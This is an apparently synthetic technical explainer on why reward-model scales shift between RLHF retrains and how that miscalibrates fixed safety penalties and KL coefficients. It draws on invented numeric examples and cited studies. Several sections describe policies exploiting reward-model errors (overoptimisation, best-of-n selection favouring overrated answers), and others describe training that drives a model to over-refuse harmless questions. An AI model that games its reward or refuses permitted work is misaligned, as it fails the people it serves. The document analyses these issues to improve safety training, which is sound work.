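# Keeping safety penalties calibrated when reward model scales are arbitrary

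## What comparisons fix in a reward, and what a penalty needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers collect comparisons, in which someone has marked the better of two answers to a prompt. They use these to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. They then train the language model to produce answers with high numbers. In many projects another AI model supplies the judgements, and the procedure is otherwise the same. Because an answer can please its reader and still be dangerous, developers often subtract a safety penalty from the reward when an answer breaks a safety rule.

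A developer chooses the size of the safety penalty subtracted from the reward, and it stays fixed until someone changes it. The reward comes from a model that developers refit whenever they have new data, a new base model or a new loss function. The same penalty deters less if the new reward model spreads its scores more widely than the old one did, and more if it bunches them together. How serious this is depends on what comparisons determine about a reward and what they leave open. People often say that the scale of a reward model is arbitrary, which is nearly true, but the inaccuracy matters for repairing the penalty.

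### How comparisons train a reward model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual construction. Developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the last token of an answer into one number. They run the network on the prompt with the chosen answer, and again on the prompt with the rejected one. To learn from the pair they need a rule linking two numbers to a probability of winning, and the common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and

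P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

If we write each strength as exp(r), so that the reward r can take any value, and divide top and bottom by exp(r_A), this becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The formula depends only on the difference r_A − r_B, called the margin, which equals the log-odds that A wins. A margin of 0 means even chances, a margin of 2.0 means odds of about 7.4 to 1 (88%), and a margin of 3.2 means about 24.5 to 1 (96%).

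Training adjusts the network to lower the average of −log P over the annotators' choices. The slope of this loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − P), so each pair pushes its two rewards apart in proportion to the probability the network still gives to the choice the annotator rejected. The push shrinks from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.12 at 2.0 and 0.04 at 3.2, but it never reaches zero.

The formula can also be read as a description of how annotators behave. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) assumes that each answer has a fixed true utility. Each annotator sees that utility with a personal bias added, and picks the answer that then looks better. If the difference between an annotator's biases for the two answers follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of annotators who pick A is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability.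 A standard logistic distribution has a fixed spread, so this assumption also sets the unit in which utility is measured.

### The offset is free for each prompt

Adding a constant b(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x shifts both answers in a comparison by the same amount, so the margin and the loss don't change. The constant can be 5 for one prompt and −2 for the next. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and lead to the same trained model under the standard objective, so this freedom does no harm in ordinary RLHF.

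Comparing answers to the same prompt does not make rewards comparable across prompts. An answer with reward 4 on one prompt may be worse than an answer with reward 1 on another, and no number of same-prompt comparisons would reveal this. The network still has to produce some offset for each prompt, which depends on its starting weights and on whatever features of the prompt happen to affect the score.

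Comparing answers to different prompts would fix the prompts' offsets relative to one another, leaving one free constant for the whole model instead of one per prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that the theory doesn't restrict annotators to same-prompt pairs, and they see potential benefits in comparing across prompts, but same-prompt pairs are still the usual practice.

Within a prompt, the margins have to add up. If A leads B by 1.0 and B leads C by 0.5, then A must lead C by 1.5. More generally, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that a set of log-odds comes from some reward exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. That reward is then unique up to an added constant, so it can't be rescaled and still match the log-odds.

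### The scale has a unit, and the unit is annotator noise

When the noise is fixed, comparisons in principle determine the scale of a Bradley–Terry reward, contrary to the common summary that the scale is arbitrary. The margin between two responses is the log-odds that annotators prefer one to the other, which can be estimated by counting their choices. If 88% of annotators prefer A to B, the margin that fits is 2.0. Multiplying all rewards by 1.6 raises the predicted share to 96%, which does not match the data, so the loss goes up.

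Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version for sequential decision problems. They compare an annotator who always picks the better option with one who errs at random, more often when the options are close in value. The errors follow the same exponential rule as Bradley–Terry, with a known noise level. The faultless annotator's choices reveal only the order of the options, so any positive multiple of the reward explains the choices equally well. The second annotator's error rate also shows how far apart the options are. Skalse and colleagues caution that this result relies "very heavily" on the precise form of the noise and on infinite data, where every pair comes up often enough for its probability to be known exactly.

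The belief that scale is arbitrary probably comes from the faultless case, and from the fact that multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which answer scores highest. Once a penalty measured in reward points is subtracted, rescaling the reward but not the penalty can change the top answer.

The noise level is also an assumption. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry from a wider family of models, which requires setting the scale of the logistic noise to one. Setting it to two would double every reward without changing any predicted choice. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) addresses the same ambiguity in a model that learns several reward weights along with a choice temperature, which controls how random the choices are. Multiplying the weights and temperature by the same constant leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so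 the method requires the weights to sum to one.

Plain Bradley–Terry training sets the temperature to one by convention instead of estimating it, so differences in annotator consistency change the reward margins. Suppose two groups of annotators agree on how much better A is than B, but a careful group picks A 96% of the time and a hurried group picks it 88% of the time. The fitted margins are 3.2 and 2.0, and both fits are correct. Retraining on more careful labels can therefore stretch the rewards by a factor of 1.6 even when nothing is wrong with the training. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* makes the related formal point that, without further restrictions, no set of choices can separate how much annotators value a difference from how much attention they pay to it.

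A Gaussian reward model brings the ambiguity into the open. It predicts two numbers for every answer, a mean reward and a standard deviation s, and the probability that A wins depends on

(r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²).

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged. Even unlimited preference data therefore can't determine the scale, so they have to add labels for whether each answer clears two fixed quality thresholds. They note that under Bradley–Terry, the fixed noise leaves only an additive constant undetermined.

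Fixing the noise in a Gaussian model also sets the scale, but at a different value. If the difference in annotator bias has a standard deviation of one, an 88% preference corresponds to a margin of about 1.18 instead of 2.0. A team that switched its loss function to the Gaussian convention would see its margins fall by about two fifths, even with the same data and predictions.

### Where the scale settles in practice

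Real training sets are far from the infinite-data case. Sun and colleagues contrast a public chatbot arena, where 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, with a typical reward-modelling set, where annotators compare each answer with one other answer, once. A single comparison records only which answer won, not that it had an 88% probability of winning, so the network has to estimate that probability from the results for similar pairs. The size of the margin it learns depends on several choices that developers do not usually think of as setting a unit.

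One factor that affects a reward's scale is how the labels record disagreement. If three of four annotators prefer A, a soft label records 0.75, and the best-fitting margin is log 3, about 1.1. A majority vote records only that A won, and for that pair alone, a larger margin always fits better. Fang and colleagues make the same point about soft labels, noting that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking its margins. Switching from majority votes to soft labels is a sensible improvement to a reward model, but it also makes the reward weaker relative to any fixed penalty.

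If one answer always beats another, Bradley–Terry can represent that probability of 1 only with an infinite margin between their rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that small samples can make a preference look certain when it is not. If the true preference is 80%, three independent judgements will all favour the better answer 51% of the time (0.8³).

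The same thing can happen to a whole dataset. If some setting of the network places every chosen answer above its rejected partner, the data are perfectly separable, and doubling all the rewards doubles every margin and lowers every term of the loss. No scale is best, so the rewards grow for as long as training continues. In practice, developers stop training, most commonly after a single pass through the data for fear of overfitting, according to Lambert. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues credit regularisation and underfitting with keeping rewards finite. On data like these, the scale of the finished model's rewards depends partly on how long it trained and how strongly its developers restrained its weights.

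Changes to the loss affect the units of the rewards more directly. Lambert describes a variant from Meta's Llama 2 models that subtracts the gap between annotators' two ratings from the margin before computing the probability. With ratings of 5 and 2, the network must reach a margin of 5.0 to get the loss that the plain version assigns at 2.0. Meta dropped the term in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it at larger scale. Any penalty carried over from Llama 2 to Llama 3 would have been applied to rewards in different units.

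Comparisons determine the reward's scale if the noise model holds and there are enough repeated judgements. Without these conditions, the scale depends on factors that have little to do with quality, and repeating the procedure may produce a different one.

### From rewards to behaviour

A developer who simply maximised the reward would get a language model that exploits the reward model's mistakes. The usual objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from the starting model, which goes by the name of the reference model, π_ref. For each prompt, training maximises

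average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the distribution over answers of the model being trained. The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over that model's own answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The KL coefficient β is the number of reward points subtracted per unit of divergence.

The safety penalty is λc(x, y), where c measures how badly answer y violates the rules and the weight λ converts that measure into reward points. The value of c can be 1 or 0 from a rule check, or a harm score from a separate network called a cost model. Training maximises the average of r − λc, minus the KL penalty. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains the reward and cost models separately and treats safety as a limit on average cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the objective as r − λ(c − d), where d is the permitted cost. For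 any given λ, d is a constant and doesn't affect which answer scores higher. *Safe RLHF* updates λ during training, while many simpler systems keep the value a developer chose.

The optimum has a closed form. For a single prompt, define a distribution q by

q(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β) / Z,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms gives

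objective = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals q, so q is the best possible model. Rafailov and colleagues give the version without a penalty, as does *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Adding a penalty does not change the mathematics, because r − λc is also a reward.

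Dividing the probabilities of two answers removes Z. Training multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by

exp((margin − λ · difference in violation) / β).

This exponent fully determines the strength of a penalty. The margin is measured in the reward model's points, λ in points per unit of violation, and β in points per unit of divergence.

### The rescaling rule

Suppose a retrain yields r′ = a·r + b(x): it stretches every margin by a factor a and shifts each prompt by its own offset. The offset adds b(x)/β to the exponent of every answer to the prompt, which multiplies all their weights by the same number, and dividing by Z removes it. The scale does not go away. With new settings λ′ and β′, the exponent is (a·r − λ′c)/β′, and it matches the old one for every answer only if a/β′ = 1/β and λ′/β′ = λ/β. That gives

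β′ = aβ and λ′ = aλ.

Both numbers have to move, and by the same factor.

In an invented example, a prompt asks for something dangerous, and the language model can either comply or refuse. The reward model, trained on judgements of helpfulness, scores the unsafe answer 2.0 higher than the refusal. The violation is 1 for the unsafe answer and 0 for the refusal, with λ = 3 and β = 0.5. The exponent is (2.0 − 3)/0.5 = −2, so the reward term multiplies the odds of the unsafe answer by exp(−2), or about 0.14. If the starting model complied 20% of the time, the trained model complies about 3% of the time.

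Now suppose retraining the reward model multiplies all margins by 1.6. The unsafe answer then leads by 3.2, which exceeds the penalty. The exponent becomes 0.4 and the factor exp(0.4), or 1.49. The same starting model ends up complying about 27% of the time, so training with a safety penalty has made it less safe. Any multiplier above 1.5 has this effect, because 1.5 times the original margin of 2.0 equals the penalty of 3.0. The usual check on a reward model would not detect the problem, because it counts how often the chosen answer in a held-out pair gets the higher score, and multiplying all margins by the same amount doesn't change that count.

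| Settings in the invented example | Margin | λ | β | Exponent | Factor on the odds of the unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.14 |
| Retrain, old settings | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.49 |
| Retrain, only β rescaled | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| Retrain, only λ rescaled | 3.2 | 4.8 | 0.5 | −3.2 | 0.04 |
| Retrain, both rescaled | 3.2 | 4.8 | 0.8 | −2.0 | 0.14 |

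Rescaling only β barely helps. Rescaling only λ is a partial fix that puts reward and penalty back in proportion, so the unsafe answer is again the worse of the two. But the total is then 1.6 times as large while the weight on the KL penalty is unchanged, so the model moves further from its starting point on every prompt, including those where safety plays no part. A developer who looked only at the unsafe answer would count the 0.04 as a gain and miss this wider shift.

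The rule changes if the cost model is also retrained. If its scores stretch by a factor k, the penalty weight must become aλ/k. The rule also changes in programs that arrange the terms differently. *Safe RLHF* divides the combined objective by 1 + λ and splits the KL term evenly between the reward side and the cost side, so the effective objective is (r − λc)/(1 + λ) minus half of β times the divergence. To preserve behaviour, λ must still grow by a factor of a, but β must grow by a factor of a(1 + λ)/(1 + aλ). With λ = 3 and a = 1.6, that factor is only 1.10, so using the simple rule would hold the model too close to its starting point.

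### When the scale shrinks

A retrain that compresses the margins makes the penalty too strong. In the example, halving the margins changes the exponent for the unsafe answer to (1.0 − 3)/0.5 = −4 and the factor to 0.02. This looks like an improvement on dangerous prompts but causes problems on other prompts.

A second invented prompt is a question about safe doses of a common medicine. The helpful answer scores 1.5 higher than a refusal, and the cost model gives it a violation of 0.3 because of its subject. Under the original settings the exponent is (1.5 − 0.9)/0.5 = 1.2, so training multiplies the odds of helping by 3.3. If the reward margins halve and the settings stay the same, the exponent becomes (0.75 − 0.9)/0.5 = −0.3 and the factor falls to 0.74, so training makes the language model more likely to refuse a harmless question. Halving λ to 1.5 and β to 0.25 restores the factor to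 3.3.

If the reward for helpfulness keeps shrinking, eventually only the safety signal is left. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model with four billion parameters was trained with a reward from a safety classifier alone. The model reached near-perfect safety by refusing at an extremely high rate, and its win rate on a general benchmark fell a little. A hybrid reward that also penalised excessive refusal and included a quality signal raised the safety score from about 60 to over 97 without causing so many refusals. The experiment did not vary the scale of a reward model, so it illustrates the endpoint but does not measure how fast a shrinking scale leads there. It does show that the safety score alone is not enough to tell a well-judged penalty from an excessive one.

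### How far real training follows the optimum

The rescaling rule describes the model that training would reach if it ran to the end. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested how closely actual runs follow that theory. They made controlled edits to reward models, then did 54 training runs from six starting policies based on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They forecast that each feature of the answers, such as length or the number of headings, would change in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward among answers to the same prompt. After 200 steps, the forecast explained 82% of the standardised change, and it had the right direction in all 20 cases where it was consistent across starting policies.

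Under their formula, the effect of drift depends on how violation and reward covary, which the two-answer example does not show. A uniform stretch changes the reward by (a − 1)·r, plus an offset that does not affect within-prompt covariance. The expected change in violations is then proportional to (a − 1) times the covariance between violation and reward. A larger scale therefore brings more violations where unsafe answers tend to score well on helpfulness, and fewer where the reward model already marks them down. A developer can estimate the sign of this covariance from samples before any training, and it may differ between kinds of prompt.

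Wang and colleagues also found limits to what the theory predicts about β. The initial response to an edit did not depend on β, and the later response levelled off at about half the size that 1/β implies. In the early phase, the speed of change depends on the learning rate and the size of the reward signal, so multiplying r, λ and β each by 1.6 leaves the end point unchanged but makes the initial change 1.6 times as fast. Two short runs could then differ even though the rule holds exactly. Lowering the learning rate by the same factor would compensate, and an optimiser that normalises the size of its steps already removes part of the difference.

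In one experiment, the long-run response looked as if an extra, unstated coefficient of roughly 0.003 to 0.007 had been added to β, which was set to 0.005. If that extra part stays the same when the reward is multiplied by a, which Wang and colleagues did not test, multiplying β by a rescales only part of the total coefficient. The rule for λ is more reliable because it keeps reward and penalty in proportion at every step, whether or not training reaches the optimum. The rule for β is better treated as a first setting, to be checked against how far the new model actually moves.

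### Thresholds and bent scales

Some systems use the reward model itself to trigger the penalty. For example, a developer might subtract a fixed amount whenever an answer scores below a threshold t, on the theory that very low rewards signal a problem. If retraining changes the reward from r to a·r + b(x), the test becomes r < (t − b(x))/a, so the offset b(x), which has no effect elsewhere, now helps determine which answers are penalized. Suppose the threshold is −1 and an unsafe answer scores −1.5. If the new model scores every answer to that prompt one point higher, the unsafe answer scores −0.5 and is no longer penalized. The margins and the comparison loss are unchanged, and rescaling λ and β does not fix the problem. Restoring the old behaviour would require a separate threshold for each prompt, a·t + b(x), but same-prompt comparisons contain no information about b(x).

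A cost model trained only on comparisons has the same weakness. Only the differences between its scores are meaningful. Its zero point is arbitrary, so a rule such as "average cost at most d" can change meaning with each retrain. Limiting how much the cost exceeds that of a fixed reference answer is sounder, because the offset cancels in the subtraction and only the factor a still needs correcting.

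The other difficulty is that retraining need not stretch all margins by the same factor. For example, changing from logistic to Gaussian noise multiplies the margin for an 88% preference by 0.59, but the margin for a 99% preference by 0.51. Log-odds also rise steeply near certainty, so moving a preference from 99% to 99.3% adds about 0.4 to the margin, as much as moving it from 50% to 60%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues criticise the reward for this, because training then puts as much effort into tiny gains on nearly settled questions as into large gains on open ones. The margins of nearly settled pairs also depend most on how long the reward model trained, so a longer run can enlarge the big margins and leave the small ones about the same.

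Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a retrain moves one unsafe answer's lead over a refusal from 2.0 to 2.4 and another's from 1.0 to 1.6. The first lead has been multiplied by 1.2 and the second by 1.6. Under the original λ of 3 and β of 0.5, their factors were 0.14 and 0.018. Multiplying λ and β by 1.2 restores the first factor but doubles the second to 0.036. Multiplying them by 1.6 restores the second but cuts the first to 0.05. No single value of a restores both. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only order answers correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best answer. That is a reasonable standard for choosing among finished answers, but it is too weak for a penalty, because a penalty is subtracted from the lead and its effect depends on the lead's size.

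Retraining can also change the order in which a reward model ranks responses. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the same base network, with the same seed and the same pairs of answers, and changed only the labels on pairs that differed in chosen features. One resulting model gave more reward to headings and less to list markers than the control did, while another did the reverse. After changes of this kind, the new reward is not a function of the old one, so no mapping between the two, linear or nonlinear, can be used to convert λ.

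## How much reward scales move between training runs

When a developer replaces one reward model with another, the new scores can differ from the old in their offset, in a scale common to all prompts, in a scale that varies with the type of prompt, and in how they rank the answers. Retraining usually changes several of these at once, and adjusting λ corrects only some of them.

If only the reward offset changes, λ needs no correction unless the penalty depends on a raw score crossing a threshold. If a change in the common scale multiplies every margin by a factor a, multiplying λ and β by a compensates exactly.

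A scale that varies with the type of prompt is harder to correct for. The two invented prompts, the dangerous request and the question about medicine doses, show why, again with λ = 3 and β = 0.5. Suppose a retrain multiplies margins by 1.3 on dangerous requests and by 0.7 on medical questions. The average of the two margins barely moves, from 1.75 to 1.83, so a check on the average would miss the change. But the unsafe answer now leads by 2.6, and the trained model complies about 10% of the time instead of 3%. On the medical question, training used to multiply the odds of helping by 3.3 and now multiplies them by 1.35. Raising λ would help with the first problem but worsen the second. The developer needs a separate λ and β for each type of prompt, and a reliable way to tell the types apart. A data imbalance can change the scale for one kind of comparison, as when a reward model at OpenAI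 came to score refusals almost as high as helpful answers.

If the new reward model ranks the answers in a different order, the developer can't convert the old penalty to the new scale. A large enough penalty can still make an unsafe answer score below a safe one, but the developer has to choose its size again.

### Sixty reward models from one dataset

*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct measurements of scale. The team trained 60 reward models on the same 99,926 comparisons, using five loss functions, four ways of labelling the pairs and three random seeds. Every model started from DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder far smaller than the networks behind current assistants, and made one pass through the data. The team then scored 22,561 fresh pairs with each model and recorded its accuracy and average absolute margin.

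With the plain Bradley–Terry loss and ordinary labels, the three seeds gave average margins of 1.446, 1.568 and 1.456. The largest margin is 8% above the smallest. Accuracy was 74.3%, 74.9% and 74.6%, so a developer comparing accuracy alone would have little reason to think the models differed.

For another part of the study, Lin and colleagues trained three more plain models with the same recipe and the same seeds. Their average margins were 1.417, 1.539 and 1.473, each within about 2% of the earlier model with the same seed. Most of the spread therefore seems to depend on the seed, although fixing the seed did not reproduce the scale exactly. The spread across all six models is 11%. Three seeds give little indication of how far the scale could move with an unlucky seed.

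Softening the labels had a larger effect. An ordinary label treats the annotator's choice as certain. The softened labels gave that choice 90% of the weight and took the other 10% from a separate model's estimate of how likely the chosen answer was to be better. The resulting targets ranged from 0.905 to 0.995 and averaged 0.96. This small change cut the average margin by 10 to 18% under the Bradley–Terry loss. Under all five losses, accuracy stayed within a percentage point of that of the model trained on ordinary labels.

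The size of the cut depended on which pairs received which labels. When each pair kept its own softened label, the model retained 90% of the original margin. When every pair from the same data source received that source's average label, it retained 83%. Shuffling the individual labels among pairs from the same source left 82%, even though the dataset still contained the same label values. Shuffling reduced the margins under all five losses and at every seed, and three independent shuffles reduced them by nearly the same amount.

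The softened labels tended to be most confident on pairs that the network also found easy. The ordinary Bradley–Terry models were right on 90% of the half of pairs with the more confident labels, and on 57% of the other half. A plausible explanation for the shuffling result is that shuffling gives some easy pairs a cautious label, which limits margins that would have grown large, and gives hard pairs a confident label that the network has trouble fitting. Whatever the reason, a developer can't predict the new scale from summary statistics of the labels.

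### Comparing the losses

The other four losses each add something to Bradley–Terry:

- NormBT weights each pair according to how far apart the network's internal representations of the two answers are.
- BSR discourages the average reward in a batch from straying far from zero.
- DARM also trains the network to tell an answer's true prompt from versions with parts masked out.
- APLOT subtracts an adaptive amount from each margin before computing the loss.

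With ordinary labels, the average margin over three seeds was 1.490 for Bradley–Terry, 1.446 for NormBT, 1.425 for BSR, 1.279 for DARM and 1.269 for APLOT. Average accuracy ranged from 73.6% to 74.6% across the five losses. The largest margin among the seeds exceeded the smallest by 10% under NormBT and by 2% under DARM.

APLOT's margins came out 15% smaller, which is a little surprising because a loss of this kind might be expected to produce larger ones, as with the Llama 2 variant. The form of a loss is evidently a poor predictor of the reward scale after training. Lin and colleagues left a sixth loss, adapted from a method called DIR, out of the comparison because its margins were near zero at all three seeds, so small that almost any fixed penalty would overwhelm the reward.

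If margins grow by a factor of a while λ stays fixed, the penalty equals λ/a in the old units. The table applies the measured factors to the two invented prompts, keeping the original λ and β. Before the scale changed, the multiplier on the odds was 0.14 for the unsafe answer and 3.3 for the helpful medical answer.

| Change to the reward model | Margin factor | Error in a fixed λ | Factor on the odds of the unsafe answer | Factor on the odds of the helpful medical answer |
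|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seed, smallest to largest margin | 1.08 | 8% too weak | 0.19 | 4.3 |
| Softened labels, each on its own pair | 0.90 | 12% too strong | 0.09 | 2.4 |
| Softened labels, shuffled | 0.82 | 22% too strong | 0.07 | 1.9 |
| Bradley–Terry to NormBT | 0.97 | 3% too strong | 0.12 | 3.0 |
| Bradley–Terry to BSR | 0.96 | 5% too strong | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| Bradley–Terry to DARM | 0.86 | 17% too strong | 0.08 | 2.2 |
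| Bradley–Terry to APLOT | 0.85 | 17% too strong | 0.07 | 2.1 |
| Bradley–Terry with ordinary labels to DARM with source-average labels | 0.67 | 50% too strong | 0.04 | 1.2 |

Changing only the seed would do moderate damage, raising the trained model's rate of compliance with the dangerous request from 3.3% to 4.5%. The last row combines two changes that a team could easily make in the same release. Accuracy would fall by only about a point, but the helpful medical answer would lose nearly all of the boost that training used to give it. Making the same switch in reverse would stretch the margins by a factor of 1.5, and at that factor the unsafe answer's lead cancels the penalty in the invented example.

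### Whether a single factor describes the change

The scale could vary between kinds of answer without these averages showing it. Lin and colleagues tested this for the Bradley–Terry and APLOT losses. They split the fresh prompts in two and used one half to find the factor that made the ordinary-label model's average margin match the softened-label model's. They then checked whether the same factor worked on the other half.

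Rescaling worked well on ordinary pairs. For APLOT with source-average labels, the factors for the three seeds were 0.82, 0.88 and 0.86, and the rescaled margins on the second half missed their targets by about 1% or less of the average margin. This suggests that λ can be corrected by measuring *a* on a sample. Because the factors differed between seeds, a factor measured at one seed shouldn't be reused at another.

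The researchers then edited the answers and measured how far each edit moved the reward. One set of edits changed the length or added positive, negative, agreeing or disagreeing wording, and another changed only the formatting. For the same APLOT models, the length and tone edits moved the reward 3 to 15% less than the single factor predicted, depending on the seed, and the formatting edits moved it 7 to 17% less. The Bradley–Terry models showed no clear departure from a single factor, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a departure of up to about 4% of the average margin.

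So a developer could measure the factor a correctly on ordinary pairs and still misjudge some unsafe answers. If an unsafe answer outscored the refusal mainly because it was longer or warmer in tone, its lead would have shrunk more than the score gaps in ordinary pairs did, and a λ corrected by a would be somewhat too strong for it. In most rows of the table, this error would be much smaller than the error from leaving λ uncorrected. The study did not report separate factors for dangerous, borderline and ordinary prompts, and its test pairs came from general collections of helpfulness data, so it doesn't show how much scale varies between the types of prompt that matter most to a safety penalty.

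### Ten reward heads on one network

Individual margins can also change a great deal while their average stays the same. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured this with an ensemble, a set of reward models that score the same answers. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) uses the same ensemble, so the two papers count as one source of evidence on this point.

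The ten members share every layer except the output layer. The researchers first trained a complete reward model, built on the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2B-it, on about 50,000 comparisons. They then added nine more output layers, froze the rest of the network and trained only the ten output layers, each a single linear map from the network's internal state to a score. The members are therefore not fully independent, although the papers call them independently trained, and ten full retrains could well disagree more.

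The researchers used four sets of answer pairs from RewardBench, a public test of reward models. For each pair, they computed the variance, across the ten members, of the better answer's score and of its margin over the worse answer. Scores ran from 1 to 20.

| RewardBench set | Mean variance, raw score | Mean variance, margin | Median variance, raw score | Median variance, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
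| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 4.44 | 0.01 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 4.53 | 0.24 |

The members' raw scores differ mostly by an offset that moves both answers up or down together. If their errors on the two answers were independent and about equally large, the variance of the margin would be roughly twice that of a raw score. It is about a seventh of that expected value on the Safety set and about a hundredth on Reasoning. The offset does no harm to a penalty based on margins, but it would do a lot of harm to one that applies below a fixed score. The score of a typical answer in the Safety set has a standard deviation of 2.3 points across members, even though they all learned from the same data.

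The margins still vary enough to matter, with a median variance of 0.85 on the Safety set, or a standard deviation of 0.92 points. If a developer had set a penalty of three points on this scale, a different output layer could shift an unsafe answer's lead by nearly a third of the penalty.

The variances could reflect disagreement about preferences, as Banerjee and colleagues interpret them, or differences in scale. Ten models could rank every pair identically and still show variance in their margins if some used a wider scale than others. The differences between the sets are also ambiguous, because multiplying all of a model's rewards by the same factor moves large margins further than small ones. Average margins for each member and each set would help separate a scale change common to all prompts from one that varies by prompt type, but the papers report only variances.

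They use the disagreement in training by centring each reward and dividing it by its variance across the ensemble, so that scores that vary more across its members count for less. In tests with a separate ensemble of twenty heads, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way ended up worse than its starting point in 5 to 7% of cases, compared with 28 to 64% with ordinary rewards. The division also changes the units of the reward from one answer to the next. The researchers had to rescale the result to keep it balanced with the KL penalty, and a safety penalty added afterwards would need similar care.

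### Disagreement grows as the answers change

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) explains why agreement on test data can be misleading. The team pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in their random seed, then trained each copy as a reward model five times, again varying only the seed. That gave 25 reward models for each of three tasks, at each of three sizes from 220 million to three billion parameters. They also added a term to the loss that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero, because the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if their offsets differ.

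The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data similar to their training data. At the largest model size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on a helpful assistant's replies, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The reward models often disagreed about which of a language model's own answers was best. Given 16 summaries of the same post, two of the largest reward models with different pretraining seeds picked the same favourite 40% of the time, while two that shared a pretraining seed agreed 57% of the time. With 64 summaries, the figures fell to 26% and 43%. The models were ranking the summaries differently, and more so when their base networks also differed. Retraining on a new base network is therefore likely to change the rankings in ways that correcting λ can't fix.

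The same experiment shows how selection can bias an estimate of a. A random summary scored 0.673 on average. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64, it gave its picks an average score of 2.881, a gain of 2.21 points. Models with a different pretraining seed gave the same picks an average of 2.349, a gain of 1.68, or 76% as much. Most of this gap comes from selection rather than a difference in scale, because picking the highest score partly selects for answers the model overrates. The two groups gave equal average scores when there was only one summary to choose from, and each model scored its own picks higher than the other models did. A developer who compares old and new reward models on answers that training has already tuned to the old one will therefore underestimate a and set λ too low.

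Selection also weakens a penalty, even when the reward model and its scale stay the same. Suppose a developer sets λ based on the average unsafe answer from the starting model. Training then favours the unsafe answers that score best, and these can outscore the refusal by much more than the average one did, so the same λ deters them less. The 2.2-point gain from choosing the best of 64 summaries gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be, although it was not measured on unsafe answers.

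Eisenstein and colleagues tracked this process through training runs on the summary task. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five answers per prompt and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, and it fell furthest when a low KL coefficient let the language model move further from its starting point. Agreement was also lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds. A λ that a developer matches between two reward models at the start of a run may therefore be badly matched by the end.

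Agreement between reward models doesn't guarantee quality either. In the assistant task, about 8% of answers in the preference data were formatted as lists. After training with three of five reward models that had different pretraining seeds, or with the ensemble that averaged all five, the share rose to roughly 50%. Comparing successive reward models would miss an error they all share.

### Retraining the reward model every round

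Many developers collect fresh comparisons on the current model's answers, retrain the reward model, then train the language model again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four such rounds. A reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for human annotators and supplied the "gold" score. In each round, the researchers labelled answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters, and used it to train a language model with 410 million parameters.

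Retraining the reward model on fresh data reduced the errors that come from unfamiliar answers but did not remove them. Each new reward model learned from all the comparisons collected so far, and the language model restarted from its original weights each round. The gap between the learned reward and the gold score narrowed from one round to the next, though the gains tapered off after about three rounds. Even in the fourth, the two scores diverged again once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point.

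Before comparing the distributions of scores from two reward models, Wolf and colleagues rescaled each to a mean of zero and a variance of one. That is reasonable for a reward used alone, but it removes any change in scale, which is what would miscalibrate a safety penalty with a fixed λ. By the fourth round the reward model was learning from four times as many comparisons, still with five passes through the data, so it took about four times as many training steps. Longer training can enlarge the margins between scores, which gives some reason to expect a change in scale, but the paper doesn't report whether one occurred.

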